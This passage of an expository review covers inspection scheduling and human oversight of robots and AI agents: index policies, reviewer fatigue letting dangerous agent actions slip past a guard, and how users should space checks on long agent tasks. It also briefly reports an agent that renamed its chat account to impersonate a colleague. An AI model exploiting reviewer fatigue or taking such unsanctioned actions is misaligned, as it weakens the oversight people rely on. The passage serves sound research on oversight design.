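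Abad and Iyengar tested their index policy on a simulated pool of 100 devices and five crews, each able to make one visit per event. About 5% of working devices failed between events, so the crews could barely keep up. They compared the policy with two ideal companies that can see the true state of every device. One sees it before each event, and the other only after the event, which is also when the meter readings arrive. The table gives the shortfall in profit when the meter's clock may be wrong and the size of the drop in consumption is uncertain:

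| Fluctuations relative to the expected drop | Shortfall against a company that sees failures after the event | Shortfall against a company that sees them before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 times | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Equal | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| 1.78 times | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Varies between devices | 4.0% | 6.9% |

Most of the loss comes from not seeing the devices' states. The index policy fell only 1.3% short of the optimum when it could also see every device's state before the event. The last column also shows the most the company could gain from new devices that report their own condition. Where fluctuations vary between devices, replacing all of them could recover at most the missing 6.9%, before subtracting the cost of the new devices.

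These were identical devices with known failure rates. When repair costs differed between devices, Abad and Iyengar could no longer compute the optimum, so they compared the policy with an index policy that could see the devices' states. The shortfalls were similar, but this comparison does not measure any loss from using an index.

### When a check reveals less

The simple formula for the index assumes that the inspector needs to know only the time since the last check. Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs*, show how far this holds for a single system that somebody observes only when restarting it. The system's hidden state can be almost anything, including a continuous measure of wear. If the expected running cost never falls while the system is left alone, the best policy is to restart it after a wait whose length depends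 on the state observed at the last restart. Under a further condition, roughly that a system in worse shape stays in worse shape, a worse starting state never justifies a longer wait.

An inspector with a calendar and a note of what the last visit found can therefore follow the best policy for such a system. The cost condition is reasonable for machines that wear out. It may not hold for a device that can recover by itself, for example by rebooting, because a device that was broken an hour ago may be working now.

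The theory is less complete when a check reveals the state but doesn't reset it. With two possible states, the belief is a single probability, and researchers have solved many such problems. With three or more, the belief is a list of probabilities, and there may be no natural way to order beliefs from least to most in need of a check. *Relaxed Indexability and Index Policy for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (Liu, 2021; later published in *Management Science*) proved indexability for problems of this type only when the discount factor is at most 0.5. A reward in the next period then counts at most half as much as one now, which is far too short-sighted for most maintenance.

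For other cases, Liu proposed an approximation. The exact index depends on the boundary between beliefs at which one should and shouldn't check, and this boundary has no known formula. Liu replaced it with a straight boundary based on comparing only the immediate rewards of checking. This gives a formula for an approximate index and a weaker requirement that Liu calls "relaxed indexability". The approximation is exact when there are two states.

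Liu and Jia (2026), in *From Relaxed Indexability to Exact Indexability*, improve the boundary by looking several steps ahead. If the problem is indexable, the error shrinks at least in proportion to βᵗ, where β is the discount factor and t is the number of steps. They tested 2,715 problems with three hidden states, in which the index lies between 0 and 1. 95% of the errors were below 0.022 with one step and below 0.0009 with eight. They measured these errors against a 15-step calculation because the exact indices were not available. Going from one step to eight raised the typical computing time from 0.05 to 0.14 seconds.

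They also constructed a case with three projects whose exact indices are 0.763, 0.758 and 0.510. The one-step method gives 0.720, 0.750 and 0.500, so it wrongly ranks the second project first. The two-step method restores the right order, which is all an inspector needs, though its values are still slightly off. The two projects that changed places had nearly equal indices, so choosing the wrong one once would probably do little harm.

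Meshram, Manjunath and Gopalan (2016), in *On the Whittle Index for Restless Multi-armed Hidden Markov Bandits*, study projects in which a check never reveals the state for certain, because it gives only a yes-or-no signal that may be wrong. In general, they could prove only approximate versions of the threshold rule and indexability, and only when future rewards are discounted heavily enough. Near one particular belief about the state, the best action might not follow a threshold. A demand-response company avoids this difficulty because a crew's visit always leaves the device working, however unreliable the meter was beforehand.

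### Blaming an inspector for a missed failure

Even when the crews follow the index, four or five of the 300 devices are typically broken without anyone having noticed, and nearly all of these are type C. An investigator looking into one of these failures would usually find that almost two-thirds of the crews' recent visits had gone to A and B devices, which were much less likely to have failed. That isn't negligence, though it might look like it, because visiting the C devices more often would have meant neglecting others whose failures cost up to 100 times as much.

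A fairer test is whether the inspector passed over devices with high indices to check devices with low ones. This test doesn't require a value for k, which is the same for every device, or exact failure rates. If the investigator's estimates of p are all three times too high, the order stays the same. An error about one device does matter, but the square root reduces its effect, as it does for a single machine.

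An investigator can also learn more from records of visits to many devices than from a single machine's records. An inspector who makes 30 visits in a period reveals 30 choices, each of one device over about 270 others. The investigator could quickly identify an inspector who follows failure probabilities instead of expected losses, because that inspector would leave the B devices unchecked for hundreds of periods.

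An inspector who simply rotates through the pool would be harder to fault. Rotation is easy to distinguish from the index policy, but in this pool it costs only 2% more and doesn't require estimates of p or u. Criticism of rotation becomes serious only when the devices differ greatly in risk.

An inspector can also have good reasons to depart from the index. Whittle's model assumes that devices fail independently. If an inspector finds that a device from a new batch has failed because of a manufacturing fault, the others in the batch are more likely to have the same fault, and the inspector should check them before their turn in the index order. The model also treats every device as equally easy to reach. A crew already on a street might sensibly check a second device there, even if one across the city has a higher index.

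## One person overseeing several robots or AI agents

A demand-response device gives no signal when it breaks, but a delivery robot stuck in a pothole can request help, and so can an AI agent that lacks information it needs. If several request help at once, someone has to decide which to help first. Researchers have modelled this decision for fleets of robots and, more recently, for AI agents that work for the same person.

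### Robots that get stuck

Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multirobot Assistance*, consider K robots and M human operators, each of whom can help one robot at a time. Each robot has a series of tasks, such as reaching the waypoints on a delivery route. In each time step, a robot in the normal state may finish its task, keep working on it or enter a fault state, where it stays until an operator helps. Operators can also steer a robot in the normal state, which changes its chances of finishing the task and of entering the fault state. Each robot incurs a penalty at every step until it reaches its goal, and the aim is to minimise the total discounted penalty.

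Each robot is a restless bandit, because it moves or stalls whether or not anyone attends to it. If the problem is indexable, operators go to the robots with the highest Whittle indices, which here measure how much an operator's time is worth on each robot. Dahiya and colleagues found conditions for indexability that a designer can test one robot at a time.

The conditions always hold if the operator drives a stalled robot on to its next waypoint, and finds this no harder than driving one that hasn't stalled. They can fail if the operator can only reset the robot, which must then attempt the task again. Let c be the chance per step that the robot finishes the task alone, f the chance that it stalls, h the chance that it finishes with an operator's help, and g the chance that an attempt to reset it works. If γ is the discount factor, the problem is indexable when

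g ≥ γfh / (1 − γ(1 − c)) − (1 − γ)/γ

When γ is close to 1, this condition becomes g ≥ fh/c. A robot left to itself stalls f/c times per task on average, and each stall takes up 1/g steps of an operator's time. Helping from the start takes 1/h steps. So the condition holds when rescuing the robot whenever it stalls takes no more of the operator's time, on average, than helping it throughout. If rescues took more, raising the price of operators' time could make it better to help sooner, and no single price could be used to rank the robot.

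For c = f = h = 0.3 and γ = 0.95, Dahiya and colleagues state that resets must work at least 14.62% of the time, although their formula gives about 20% for these values. The conditions for indexability are stricter than necessary. With γ = 0.99, they held in only 452 of 1,000 random cases, but a numerical test found 940 of them indexable.

Dahiya and colleagues then simulated robots crossing a city, each with seven waypoints. They could compute the optimum for teams of up to four robots and two operators, and the index policy mostly came within 5% of it. The gap grew with the number of robots per operator.

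For larger fleets, they compared the index with three other rules. A reactive rule sends operators only to stalled robots, choosing at random if there are too many to help at once. A myopic rule looks one or two steps ahead and assumes nobody will help after that. A benefit-maximising rule helps the robots that would gain most from help now, without accounting for the operators' time. The index had the lowest average cost per robot, followed by the benefit-maximising rule, the myopic rule and the reactive rule. The reactive rule leaves operators idle when no robot has stalled, although they could be steering robots through difficult stretches.

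The index is also quick to use. *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets* (Dahiya, 2023) is a doctoral thesis that includes this work. With three operators and nine robots, it reports that choosing which robots to help took 1.7 millionths of a second with the index and 62 seconds with the two-step myopic rule.

### AI agents with questions

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for the same person. One, building a sales report, asks which time zone defines a business day. The other, building a checkout, asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either agent might find the answer in existing records instead of asking.

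In their model, each agent can do some of its work without the missing information. In each period it can do some of that work or search the records, and it can also send the person a question. In each period, the person is available with probability a and answers at most one question. An agent can keep searching after it has asked, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. Each search, question and answer has a cost, and each unfinished task adds a cost per period equal to its "delay weight" w.

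Failed searches make further searching less attractive. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after four failures, it has a 4% chance.

How often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses the person's time. An agent that has other work to do while it waits for an answer may be right to ask sooner than one that has none. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of such work raises the chance that the person has to answer under the best policy from 50% to 75%.

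### Why no separate ranking is optimal

A natural way to order the questions is to score each task by its own urgency and its agent's chance of finding the answer. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal, using three tasks whose agents have nothing left to do but find the missing information:

| Task | Delay weight | Chance that one search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
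| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available, and asking and answering a question costs 0.1 in total. When only A and B are waiting, answering A first is slightly better. If the person answers A first while B's agent searches, there is a 90% chance that B will still need an answer in the next period, at a cost of 1.1, so the expected further cost is 0.99. If the person answers B first, there is a 25% chance that A will still need an answer, at a cost of 4.1, so the expected further cost is about 1.03.

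Adding C reverses the best order. Answering A first now usually leaves both B and C waiting, and the expected further loss is 2.04. Answering B first reduces it to 1.75, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A and B themselves haven't changed, so a score based on each task alone can't give the right order both with and without C. The Whittle index is such a score when it depends only on a task's own state, so it can be a good guide here but can't always be optimal.

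The policy that Wang and colleagues propose accounts for the other tasks by looking at them in pairs. It first computes the lowest expected cost of each task if it had a person to itself, Vᵢ, and of each pair of tasks that share one person, Vᵢⱼ. The extra cost of sharing is

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

Wang and colleagues call this the "pairwise price of shared attention". If neither agent has other work or can find its answer on its own, the less urgent task waits an extra 1/a periods on average, so the price is the smaller weight divided by a. For weights of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time (a = 1/2), the price is 2.

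The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding all the Vᵢ and Δᵢⱼ. In each period it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack information, so the policy correctly answers B first in the three-task example. When no search can succeed, the policy's total cost is at most twice the optimum, but there is no such general guarantee when searches can still help.

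Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks:

| Policy | Mean cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Each agent ignores the others | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
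| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

Most of the 18% to 31% saving over the three standard rules comes from choosing well between searching and asking for each task separately. An agent that does this and ignores all the others is within about 1% of the optimum on average. Accounting for shared attention matters more when many tasks compete for it, saving 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

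The policy needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. In a subset of 144 cases, wrong estimates raised its mean gap above the optimum from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the gap was 10% in one case. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, the policy did worse than letting each agent ignore the others.

Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with real AI agents, which had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less than letting each agent ignore the others, close to the model's prediction of 9.4%. But the results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. A script that always gave the right answer played the part of the person, and the agents made no mistakes, so the experiment tested how well the policies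 coordinated questions, not the quality of anyone's judgment.

### When nobody asks for help

In both models, the need for help is visible. The system that assigns operators to robots has access to every robot's state, and an AI agent always detects when it lacks information and never acts on a guess. The models therefore show which robot or agent to help, but not when to check for a silent failure. An agent that wrongly assumes customers can combine the two discounts will finish the checkout without asking a question, so ranking questions won't bring the error to the person's attention.

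If faults are hidden, the person or system assigning help has to rely on a belief about each robot's state. This belief can change quickly when a robot is late to report. Suppose that in each step a robot has a 40% chance of reaching its next waypoint and a 10% chance of stalling, and that it reports each arrival but not a stall. If it hasn't reported after one step, the chance that it has stalled is 17%. After three steps it is 58%, and after five it is 86%. An AI agent that has misunderstood its task may still report progress on time, so its reports provide little evidence either way.

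Checks for silent failures also compete with visible requests for the person's attention. Suppose one person oversees ten agents. Each fails silently once every 100 hours on average, an hour of unnoticed failure wastes $100, and a check takes two minutes. If the agents' questions take up 40 minutes of every hour, the person has time to check each agent hourly. By the index formula for silent failures, a check is then worth about 50 cents, or 25 cents per minute of attention. If questions take up 50 minutes, the person can check each agent only every two hours, and a check is worth about $2, or $1 per minute. Answering a question that saves 60 cents per minute of attention is therefore worth more than a check in the first case but less in the second, where someone who always answers questions first would miss the more valuable use of their time.

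Dahiya's thesis includes an experiment on how well people spot faults without an alert. Thirty-nine people watched video from either four or nine robots and reported any that had stopped, were circling or were turning from side to side. The faults lasted at least 20 seconds, and 30 on average. Most people reported more than 70% of the faults with four robots, but people reported significantly fewer with nine. Even an ideal observer might do worse with nine. If it takes three seconds to judge each video, checking four takes 12 seconds but checking nine takes 27, which is long enough for the shortest faults to start and end unseen.

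In some sessions, other tasks interrupted the participants, who either answered questions about a possibly faulty robot or typed a message to a colleague. The interruptions, especially the messages, made the work feel harder but had no significant effect on how many faults people reported or how quickly they reported them. However, if a fault began during an interruption, the clock started only when the person returned to the videos, so the measured times leave out the delay before they returned. The robots were also faulty about 30% of the time, so participants had far more reason to keep looking than someone whose agents rarely fail.

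### Following a computed schedule

Even when the need for help is visible, a schedule that is optimal in a model may not be best for real operators. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues tested this with a simulated search mission in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (2011). One person had eight minutes to send robots into a building, help them pick up objects and get them out. To pick up an object, the person had to find a named city on a map. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

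In a first study, 16 people managed teams of two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six. With eight, people could have ignored the extra robots, but only three did. The others tended to send in too many and then didn't have time to get them all out.

Crandall and colleagues used these data to build a simulation of the mission and searched for the best order for attending to robots in each minute. The simulation predicted that following this order would raise the average score with eight robots by nearly three points. Twelve new participants then managed eight robots in three modes. In Manual mode, they chose which robot to help. In Guided mode, the computer highlighted the robots it recommended, and in Auto mode, it chose the robot for them.

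The predicted gain did not appear. Auto mode had the lowest average score, although the differences between the modes were not statistically significant (p = 0.609). With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Small errors in the model explained much of why its prediction failed. A computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time to find a city from 20 seconds to 15. Crandall and colleagues corrected the model for this, but it still predicted that people would collect more objects than they did. Each time people in Auto mode turned to another robot, they took about 1.6 seconds longer to deal with it than the model assumed, apparently because they hadn't chosen the robot and needed time to understand its situation. Imposing the schedule had therefore changed one of the quantities that Crandall and colleagues used to calculate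 it. Once they added the extra time to the model, its predictions matched the results.

They concluded that such models should guide operators, not dictate to them. Eight of the 12 participants liked Guided mode best, and eight liked Auto mode least, even though Auto mode felt like less work. Several said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. But Guided mode didn't significantly improve scores either, so the argument for guidance is that most participants preferred it and could ignore a bad recommendation.

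The study also gives a reason not to judge people by how closely they follow a computed schedule. Participants in Manual mode scored no worse than those who followed the schedule almost exactly, although their choices matched it only about half the time, compared with 30% for random choices. An investigator who relied on the schedule could have mistaken this for poor attention. The best schedule also depended on how quickly a person could find a city on the map, so one standard would not have been fair to everyone.

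### Reviewers who get tired

Many AI agents pause before risky actions, such as deleting files or deploying code, and wait for a person's approval. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens if the reviewer becomes less reliable as requests pile up. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

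r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until reliability reaches 20%.

Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. By Turan's own labels, 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. These are the shares of dangerous actions that got through:

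| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, sending everything to the reviewer is worse than sending about two-thirds. But this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real reviewers. The miss rates are high partly because the guard was poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

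The result also depends on the order of the reviews. Even a tired reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, so an extra review does harm only by making the reviewer more tired for the ones that follow. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding less risky ones at the end would never let more danger through. But agents usually need an answer before they can continue, so reviewers often have to take requests as they arrive.

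Under this model, whether an extra review is worth making depends on the actions still to come. Suppose a fresh reviewer has a long queue ahead, in which a share s of the actions are dangerous. One more review at the start moves every later one back a place. Reliability falls from 100% to 20% over the whole queue, so the extra review causes 0.8s additional misses on average. It is worth making only if the action's own chance of being dangerous is more than 0.8s. This threshold is 53% in Turan's set, where two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, and 0.8% in a queue where 1% are dangerous.

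Fatigue also changes the best interval between checks. The square-root rule assumes that each check costs k and has the same chance of missing a failure, however many checks the person makes. Suppose instead that a person can make up to 25 checks in an eight-hour shift without missing a failure, but each check beyond 25 raises the chance of a miss on every check by two percentage points. With 25 checks, a failure goes unnoticed for 9.6 minutes on average. With 50, the checks come twice as often, but each has a 50% chance of missing a failure, and the average delay rises to 14.4 minutes. Even if k is zero, the best number is 25 checks per shift.

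Whittle's method also has difficulty when operators tire, because helping one robot now makes them worse at helping another later, so the robots are no longer separate problems. One remedy is to include the operator's workload in the state. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, do this for an AI system that decides which cases to pass to a human expert. Their method did better on several datasets than methods that assume constant human performance, and it also worked for experts whose fatigue patterns were not in its training data.

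The designer may not know in advance how good the operator is. Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, point out that Dahiya and colleagues assume known success rates. Costen and colleagues instead have robots bid for the operator's help, with each bid reflecting how much the robot would benefit and how much the system would learn about the operator's ability. This method outperformed Dahiya and colleagues' method in two test domains. However, it assumes that the operator's underlying ability is constant, so it doesn't describe someone who gets worse during a shift.

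Fatigue also complicates blame. Suppose a reviewer approves a destructive command that is the 90th request of the day. By Turan's formula with C = 50, the reviewer had only a 20% chance of catching it. Whoever set the guard's threshold may bear more responsibility than the reviewer, particularly if most of the first 89 requests were harmless. An investigator making that argument about a real case would need to know how quickly people tire when reviewing agents' actions, and Turan knew of no study that had measured this.

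## An AI agent on a long task: where to place the user's checks

An AI agent that fills a shopping cart or edits a photograph may take a dozen steps, and a mistake in an early step can spoil everything after it. Checking every step may take the user as long as doing the job by hand, but if the user checks only the finished result, the agent may have to redo most of the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) drew on inspection models from reliability engineering to find the schedule of checks that takes the least time.

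### How users recover from an agent's mistake

The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents. Each person gave the agents five tasks: booking travel, buying pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image, and cooking soup in the video game *Overcooked*. Participants checked every step of the first task, but checked the other four only at the end.

Most of the 40 trials followed the same cycle. The person first compared the final screenshot with what they wanted (confirm). If something looked wrong, they read the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one (diagnose). They then told the agent how to fix it (correct), and the agent repeated its work from that step on (redo). All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis, and 33 to correction. In two invoice trials, people fixed the spreadsheet themselves because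 the errors were minor.

A user who finds a bad result knows only that something went wrong since the last check and still has to diagnose the problem, whereas in the generator model a test that finds a failure ends the search. The agents' logs could also mislead the user, as when one recorded a click on July 4th but the screenshot showed July 9th.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One agent let users take control at any moment, but six participants said this still left them unsure when to look. In five trials, participants failed to identify an error. The model that Zhou and colleagues built on these observations nevertheless assumes that a check always reveals whether the work so far is right.

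### The expected time of a schedule

Suppose the user has just verified the first i steps. Let V(i) be the least expected time still to come. A confirmation takes c, diagnosing one step takes d, and redoing one step takes r. Step m succeeds with probability pₘ, and P(i, j) is the probability that every step after i succeeds, up to and including j. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is

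T(i, j) = c + P(i, j)·V(j) + Σ P(i, m − 1)·(1 − pₘ)·[(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

where m runs from i + 1 to j. The user always pays for the confirmation. If all the steps are right, the user carries on from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, the user reads m − i steps to find it, the agent redoes everything from m to j, and only the steps before m count as verified. The formula leaves out the agent's first run and the time it takes to write corrections, because neither depends on when the checks happen.

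V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible j. Dynamic programming can find it by working backwards from the last step, where a check is compulsory.

In Zhou and colleagues' example, an agent takes five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and c, d and r all equal 1. When only step 5 remains, the user checks after it. The step fails with probability 0.15, in which case it takes one unit to diagnose and one to redo, and the user must then check it again. The expected total is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15·(2 + V(4)), which gives 1.53. When steps 4 and 5 remain, checking after each takes an expected 3.06 units and checking once at the end takes 2.39, so one check is better.

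Carrying this back to the start gives these expected times, if the user follows the best schedule after the first check:

| First check after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time | 7.69 | 7.51 | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |

The first check should come after step 2 and, if it finds no error, the next should come after step 5. The first gap is shorter because the first two steps are the riskiest. The chance that both succeed is 49%, while the chance that the last three succeed is 65%. If the first check shows that step 2 went wrong, the agent has to attempt a risky step again, so the next check should come after step 3 instead of step 5. A user who checked every step would need 8.96, and one who checked only at the end would need 9.68.

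### A square-root rule for steps

A simple formula gives nearly the same answer when every step has the same small chance of error, e. The derivation is not Zhou and colleagues' own. Suppose the user checks every n steps. Confirmation then takes c/n per step. An error occurs in about one interval in 1/(ne), and on average it falls in the middle. The user therefore diagnoses about n/2 steps and the agent redoes about n/2. The time per step is roughly

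c/n + en(d + r)/2

and this is smallest at

n = √(2c / (e(d + r)))

This is the square-root rule with steps in place of hours. The confirmation time is the check cost k, the error rate is λ, and d + r is the undetected-failure cost u. If the confirmation time, d and r are all equal, the user should check every 5 steps when 4% of steps fail, and every 50 steps when 0.04% fail.

The formula works acceptably even when errors are common. In the five-step example, the first two steps fail 30% of the time and the last three about 13% on average. The formula gives intervals of 1.8 and 2.7 steps, which round to two and three, the best schedule. For image editing, Zhou and colleagues' simulations use 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to diagnose a step, 10 seconds to redo one and a 9% chance of error. The formula gives an interval of 4.1 steps, and on a very long task the best schedule under the full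 recursion is also a check every four steps.

A task, like a session, can be too short for a check. An intermediate check is worth making only if the task is longer than about √2 times this interval. With the same times and a 1% chance of error, the threshold is about 17.5 steps, so Zhou and colleagues' program placed no intermediate checks in a 16-step task at that error rate.

Although d and r enter the formula together, redoing and diagnosis times depend differently on where the error occurs. Redoing takes longest when the error came just after the last check, because more work depends on it. Diagnosis takes longest when the error came just before the next check, because the user reads through all the good steps first. Users could shorten diagnosis by looking at the middle step first and then halving the remaining range each time. If each look still took one unit of time, the best interval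 would rise from 50 steps to about 69 at an error rate of 0.04%, but only from five to about six at 4%.

A user's best interval between checks also depends on what they do while the agent works. Zhou and colleagues count all the time the agent spends redoing steps as lost to the user. This is right for a user who waits, but one who does other work meanwhile loses almost nothing. Setting r to zero for this user lengthens the best interval in the image-editing example from four steps to nine or ten. An observer might wrongly judge them complacent for checking half as often as the published schedule recommends.

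### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task. They fixed the agent's speed and mistakes in advance, and based the mistakes on real failures, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the computed checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Each of these six runs contained one planted error. A seventh run had none, so that participants couldn't count on finding one.

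| Task | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved by the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 7.5% |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 15.6% |

The schedule cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to think about. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the schedule, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference.

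The assumed success rates imply an average of about one error per run. In real use, however, about a third of runs would contain no error, and intermediate checks would only slow those runs down. Other runs would contain several errors.

The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the error came late. The model predicts this pattern when redoing a step takes longer than diagnosing one. With the image-editing times above and one check at the end, an error in step 1 requires 3 seconds of diagnosis and 120 seconds of redoing steps, while an error in step 12 requires 36 seconds of diagnosis and 10 seconds of redoing.

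Real errors may come early more often than the experiment's did. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace where the failure began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median failure began 18% of the way through. With a constant error rate and the experiment's success rates, the median first error in a failed run would come about 37% of the way through. If 18% is typical, intermediate checks should save more than 13.54%. But the systems may have made many errors, in which case the first would come early even at a constant rate.

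Wang and colleagues also describe a run outside those 95, set in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier step would not have fixed the mistake, because the account would still have had the wrong name.

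The time-based model does not account for such losses, and Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions. These checks have to come before the action. If 1% of steps fail and the user last checked five steps ago, there is about a 5% chance that something is already wrong. A ten-second check is then worthwhile if acting on a mistake would do more harm than losing 200 seconds of the user's time, as it nearly always would when making a payment or deleting a database.

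The experiment compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so it is better evidence for having some intermediate checks than for this particular schedule. Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations comparing the schedule with randomly placed checks. The schedule did only slightly better when the average number of checks was well chosen. The user's time therefore depends more on how many checks there are than on where they fall. Even the number does not have to be exact. In the image-editing example, checking every eight steps instead of every four raises the time for checks and recovery by 24%, from 6.4 to 8.0 seconds a step. The agent also needs ten seconds to carry out each step, so the whole task takes only about 9% longer.

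The experiment also tested an imposed schedule, in which the agent paused at each checkpoint and the participant had to look. Participants didn't choose when to check, so we can't tell from the results whether they would check too rarely, too often or about right on their own. Their comments give a little evidence of what they would do. Some wanted more checks on important tasks and fewer on tasks that seemed easy. Many thought shopping was trivial, although it had the highest error rate per step and so needed frequent checks under the schedule.

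### Agents that make fewer mistakes

Zhou and colleagues motivated their work with benchmarks on which agents completed 30% to 60% of tasks. The agents used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are long out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

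We can turn these figures into rough checking intervals by assuming that errors come at a constant rate and that each step would take a person five minutes. A one-hour task then has 12 steps, and a 50% chance of completing it implies an error rate of about 5.6% per step. A 27-hour task has 324 steps, so the same chance of completing it implies an error rate of about 0.2% per step. If confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step all take equal time, the best checking interval rises from about four steps to about 22. The newer agent can complete tasks 27 times as long with the same 50% chance of success, but its user should still check it after about every two hours' worth of human work, or about 15 times over a 27-hour task.

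These are averages across many tasks. A user needs the error rate for their own task, and Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating the estimate as each step turns out right or wrong. Suppose the user starts with the equivalent of nine successes and one failure, an error rate of 10%. After 90 more verified successes, the estimate falls to 1%. With equal times, the best interval between checks grows from about three steps to ten.

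It therefore makes sense for a user to check an agent less often as it proves itself, provided that only verified steps count as successes. Counting unchecked steps as successes would make the agent seem more reliable the less often it was checked. An agent that fails on 4% of steps makes ten errors in about 250 steps, so its user can learn the rate within days, but at a failure rate of 0.04%, ten errors take about 25,000 steps.

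### Tracing failures back to a step

A developer who has the results of thousands of runs faces a related problem, which is to learn which steps cause the failures. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a limit on how much the final results can reveal. Imagine comparing runs in which an early step was good with runs in which it was bad. Each later step blurs the difference, because good and bad starts can lead to similar situations. Let η be the largest share of the difference that survives one step, and let Δ² measure how different the two kinds of run are at first. To judge a step from a check L steps later, a developer needs at least

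(1 − ε)² / (η^L · Δ²)

runs, where ε is the tolerated error, counting both false alarms and misses. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with L.

With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million runs, a developer can judge steps as far back as about 110 before the check. Doubling the runs extends this range by fewer than seven steps. If η is 0.7, the range falls to about 32 steps.

An intermediate check shortens the distance from a step to the next check, so the hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest gap. Emadi proves that if every step loses information at the same rate, evenly spaced checks make that hardest step as easy to judge as possible. If some steps lose information faster than others, the developer should place each check as late as the limit allows, which puts more checks where the loss is fastest. For the number of runs to grow no faster than some power of the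 task's length H, the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to H/log H, which is almost as fast as H itself.

Even spacing is also best under the square-root rule when every step is equally risky. There, the user of a single agent wants to save time, and the best gap depends on the error rate and the length of a check. Emadi's developer instead wants to learn from many runs, and the longest workable gap depends on the number of runs and how quickly the evidence fades. That limit applies to a company that hopes to estimate each step's success rate from final results alone. Such a company would have trouble supplying the probabilities that a computed schedule requires, particularly for the early steps, where a missed error does the most damage. The limit doesn't apply to a user who opens the log and reads the steps, as Zhou and colleagues' participants did.

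### When people check agents now

Most users of agents have no computed schedule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others about how they supervise coding agents. These are the answers of the 107 who reached the questions on oversight, and who could choose more than one:

| How practitioners oversee an agent | Share |
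|---|---|
| Interrupt or redirect it while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

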